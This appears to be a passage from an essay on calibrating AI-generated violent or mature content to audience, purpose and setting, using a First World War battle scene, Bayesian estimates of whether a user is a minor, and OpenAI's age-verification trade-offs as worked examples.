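*F* is the set of answers that fixed limits prohibit for everyone. *S* is the severity of the answer in context on one dimension, such as violence or language. *T* is the highest severity acceptable on that dimension for audience *a*, purpose *p* and place *l*. A draft fails if *S* exceeds *T* on any dimension.

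Suppose a user asks for a scene in which a young soldier crosses a battlefield in 1916 and sees his friend killed. The model's first draft describes the wound in detail and includes some swearing. The table scores the draft on a scale from 0 to 4 and compares it with three invented settings.

| Dimension | First draft | School tool, ages 12–13 | Adult novelist | General assistant, age unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
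| Detail of injuries | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Distress | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Swearing | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Result | | Rewrite | Allow | Rewrite |

The model gives the novelist the first draft. In the general version, the friend is hit and there is blood, but the soldier keeps running and the scene does not dwell on the injury. In the school version, the friend stops answering in the middle of a joke, and the soldier understands why only when he reaches the trench. All three scenes can be sad and well written. If the novelist wanted the sergeant to give working bomb instructions, the model should refuse, because that falls under *F* in every setting.

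Sometimes one answer can suit every likely audience. In another example from the Model Spec, a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real, and the model answers without spoiling the belief, in case a parent is reading with a child. An adult loses very little from that answer, but a war novelist would lose more if the model treated every reader as a twelve-year-old. The general assistant should therefore say that it kept the description of injuries brief and explain how an adult can get a stronger version.

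### When the evidence changes

Suppose the user of the general assistant continues the conversation. The next table shows the chance that the user is a minor, calculated with Bayes' rule, which updates the odds after each piece of evidence. The odds start at one to nine.

| Turn | What the system learns | Chance that the user is a minor | Limit on injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about age | 10% | 2 |
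| 2 | "It's for my Year 8 history homework" | 82% | 1 |
| 3 | "Make it gorier. I'm 25" | 69% | 1 |
| 4 | The user passes an age check | 2% | 3 |

The calculation assumes that minors are 40 times as likely as adults to mention Year 8 homework, which changes the odds that the user is a minor to 40 to 9. It also assumes that adults are only twice as likely as minors to claim to be 25, because a child who wants more gore has a reason to lie. That lowers the odds to 20 to 9, which is still far too high to relax the limit. The result of the age check decides whether to relax it, because in this example the check passes 95% of adults and only 1% of minors.

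The system should accept a user's claim to be a child more readily than a claim to be an adult, since few adults gain anything by pretending to be children. The drawback is that an adult who jokes about having homework may be mistaken for a child and get a milder scene until the misunderstanding is cleared up.

At turn 5, the user says she is a teacher and will give the scene to her class. The limit on injuries should go back to 1, even though she is certainly an adult, because *a* has to describe the people who will read the answer. If she then asks for a franker account of battlefield wounds for her own preparation, the limit can go back up to 3. An account-level age setting can't distinguish between these requests, so the model still has to consider the purpose of each.

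If the user had been a teenager and had asked to act out the battle with the model as his sergeant, even the school version would have broken OpenAI's rule on violent role-play. A company would need to add role-play to *F* for teenagers or treat it as a dimension with a threshold of zero.

### Where it goes wrong

The formula depends on accurate severity scores. If each of five dimensions has a 3% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the formula would block about 14% of acceptable answers (1 − 0.97⁵). Most of these errors would probably involve scenes near a threshold, where human raters also disagree. A company could send only those scenes for a second check, which would cost less than checking everything twice.

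Instructions and evidence can also conflict. Suppose an operator states that all its users are adults, but a user mentions that she is 13. The operator's instructions take priority over hers, but her remark is evidence that the operator is wrong about her, rather than an instruction. OpenAI's rules for minors take priority over the operator's in any case. The model should at least stop relying on the operator's statement for that conversation.

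A simpler problem is that ChatGPT may drop the oldest part of a very long chat when it no longer fits, and the user may not know. If a child gave her age in the first message, the model could lose it by the hundredth. Common Sense Media warned in an earlier assessment of ChatGPT that chatbots become less safe in long conversations. Software should store the age category outside the chat, where a long conversation or a persuasive message can't change it. Common Sense Media's test with the adult accounts shows that the chat and the account also have to exchange information.

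Better evidence of age usually requires users to give up some privacy. OpenAI's age prediction also analyses the habits of adults who will never see the teen version, and any adult it mistakes for a teenager has to verify their age through Persona to leave that version. Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once they verify it, so users have to choose between having their habits analysed and submitting a selfie or document.

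OpenAI can choose between its adult and teen settings without a full date of birth. Persona could just confirm that an adult user is over 18. For a teenager, OpenAI would also need the date when the protections should end.
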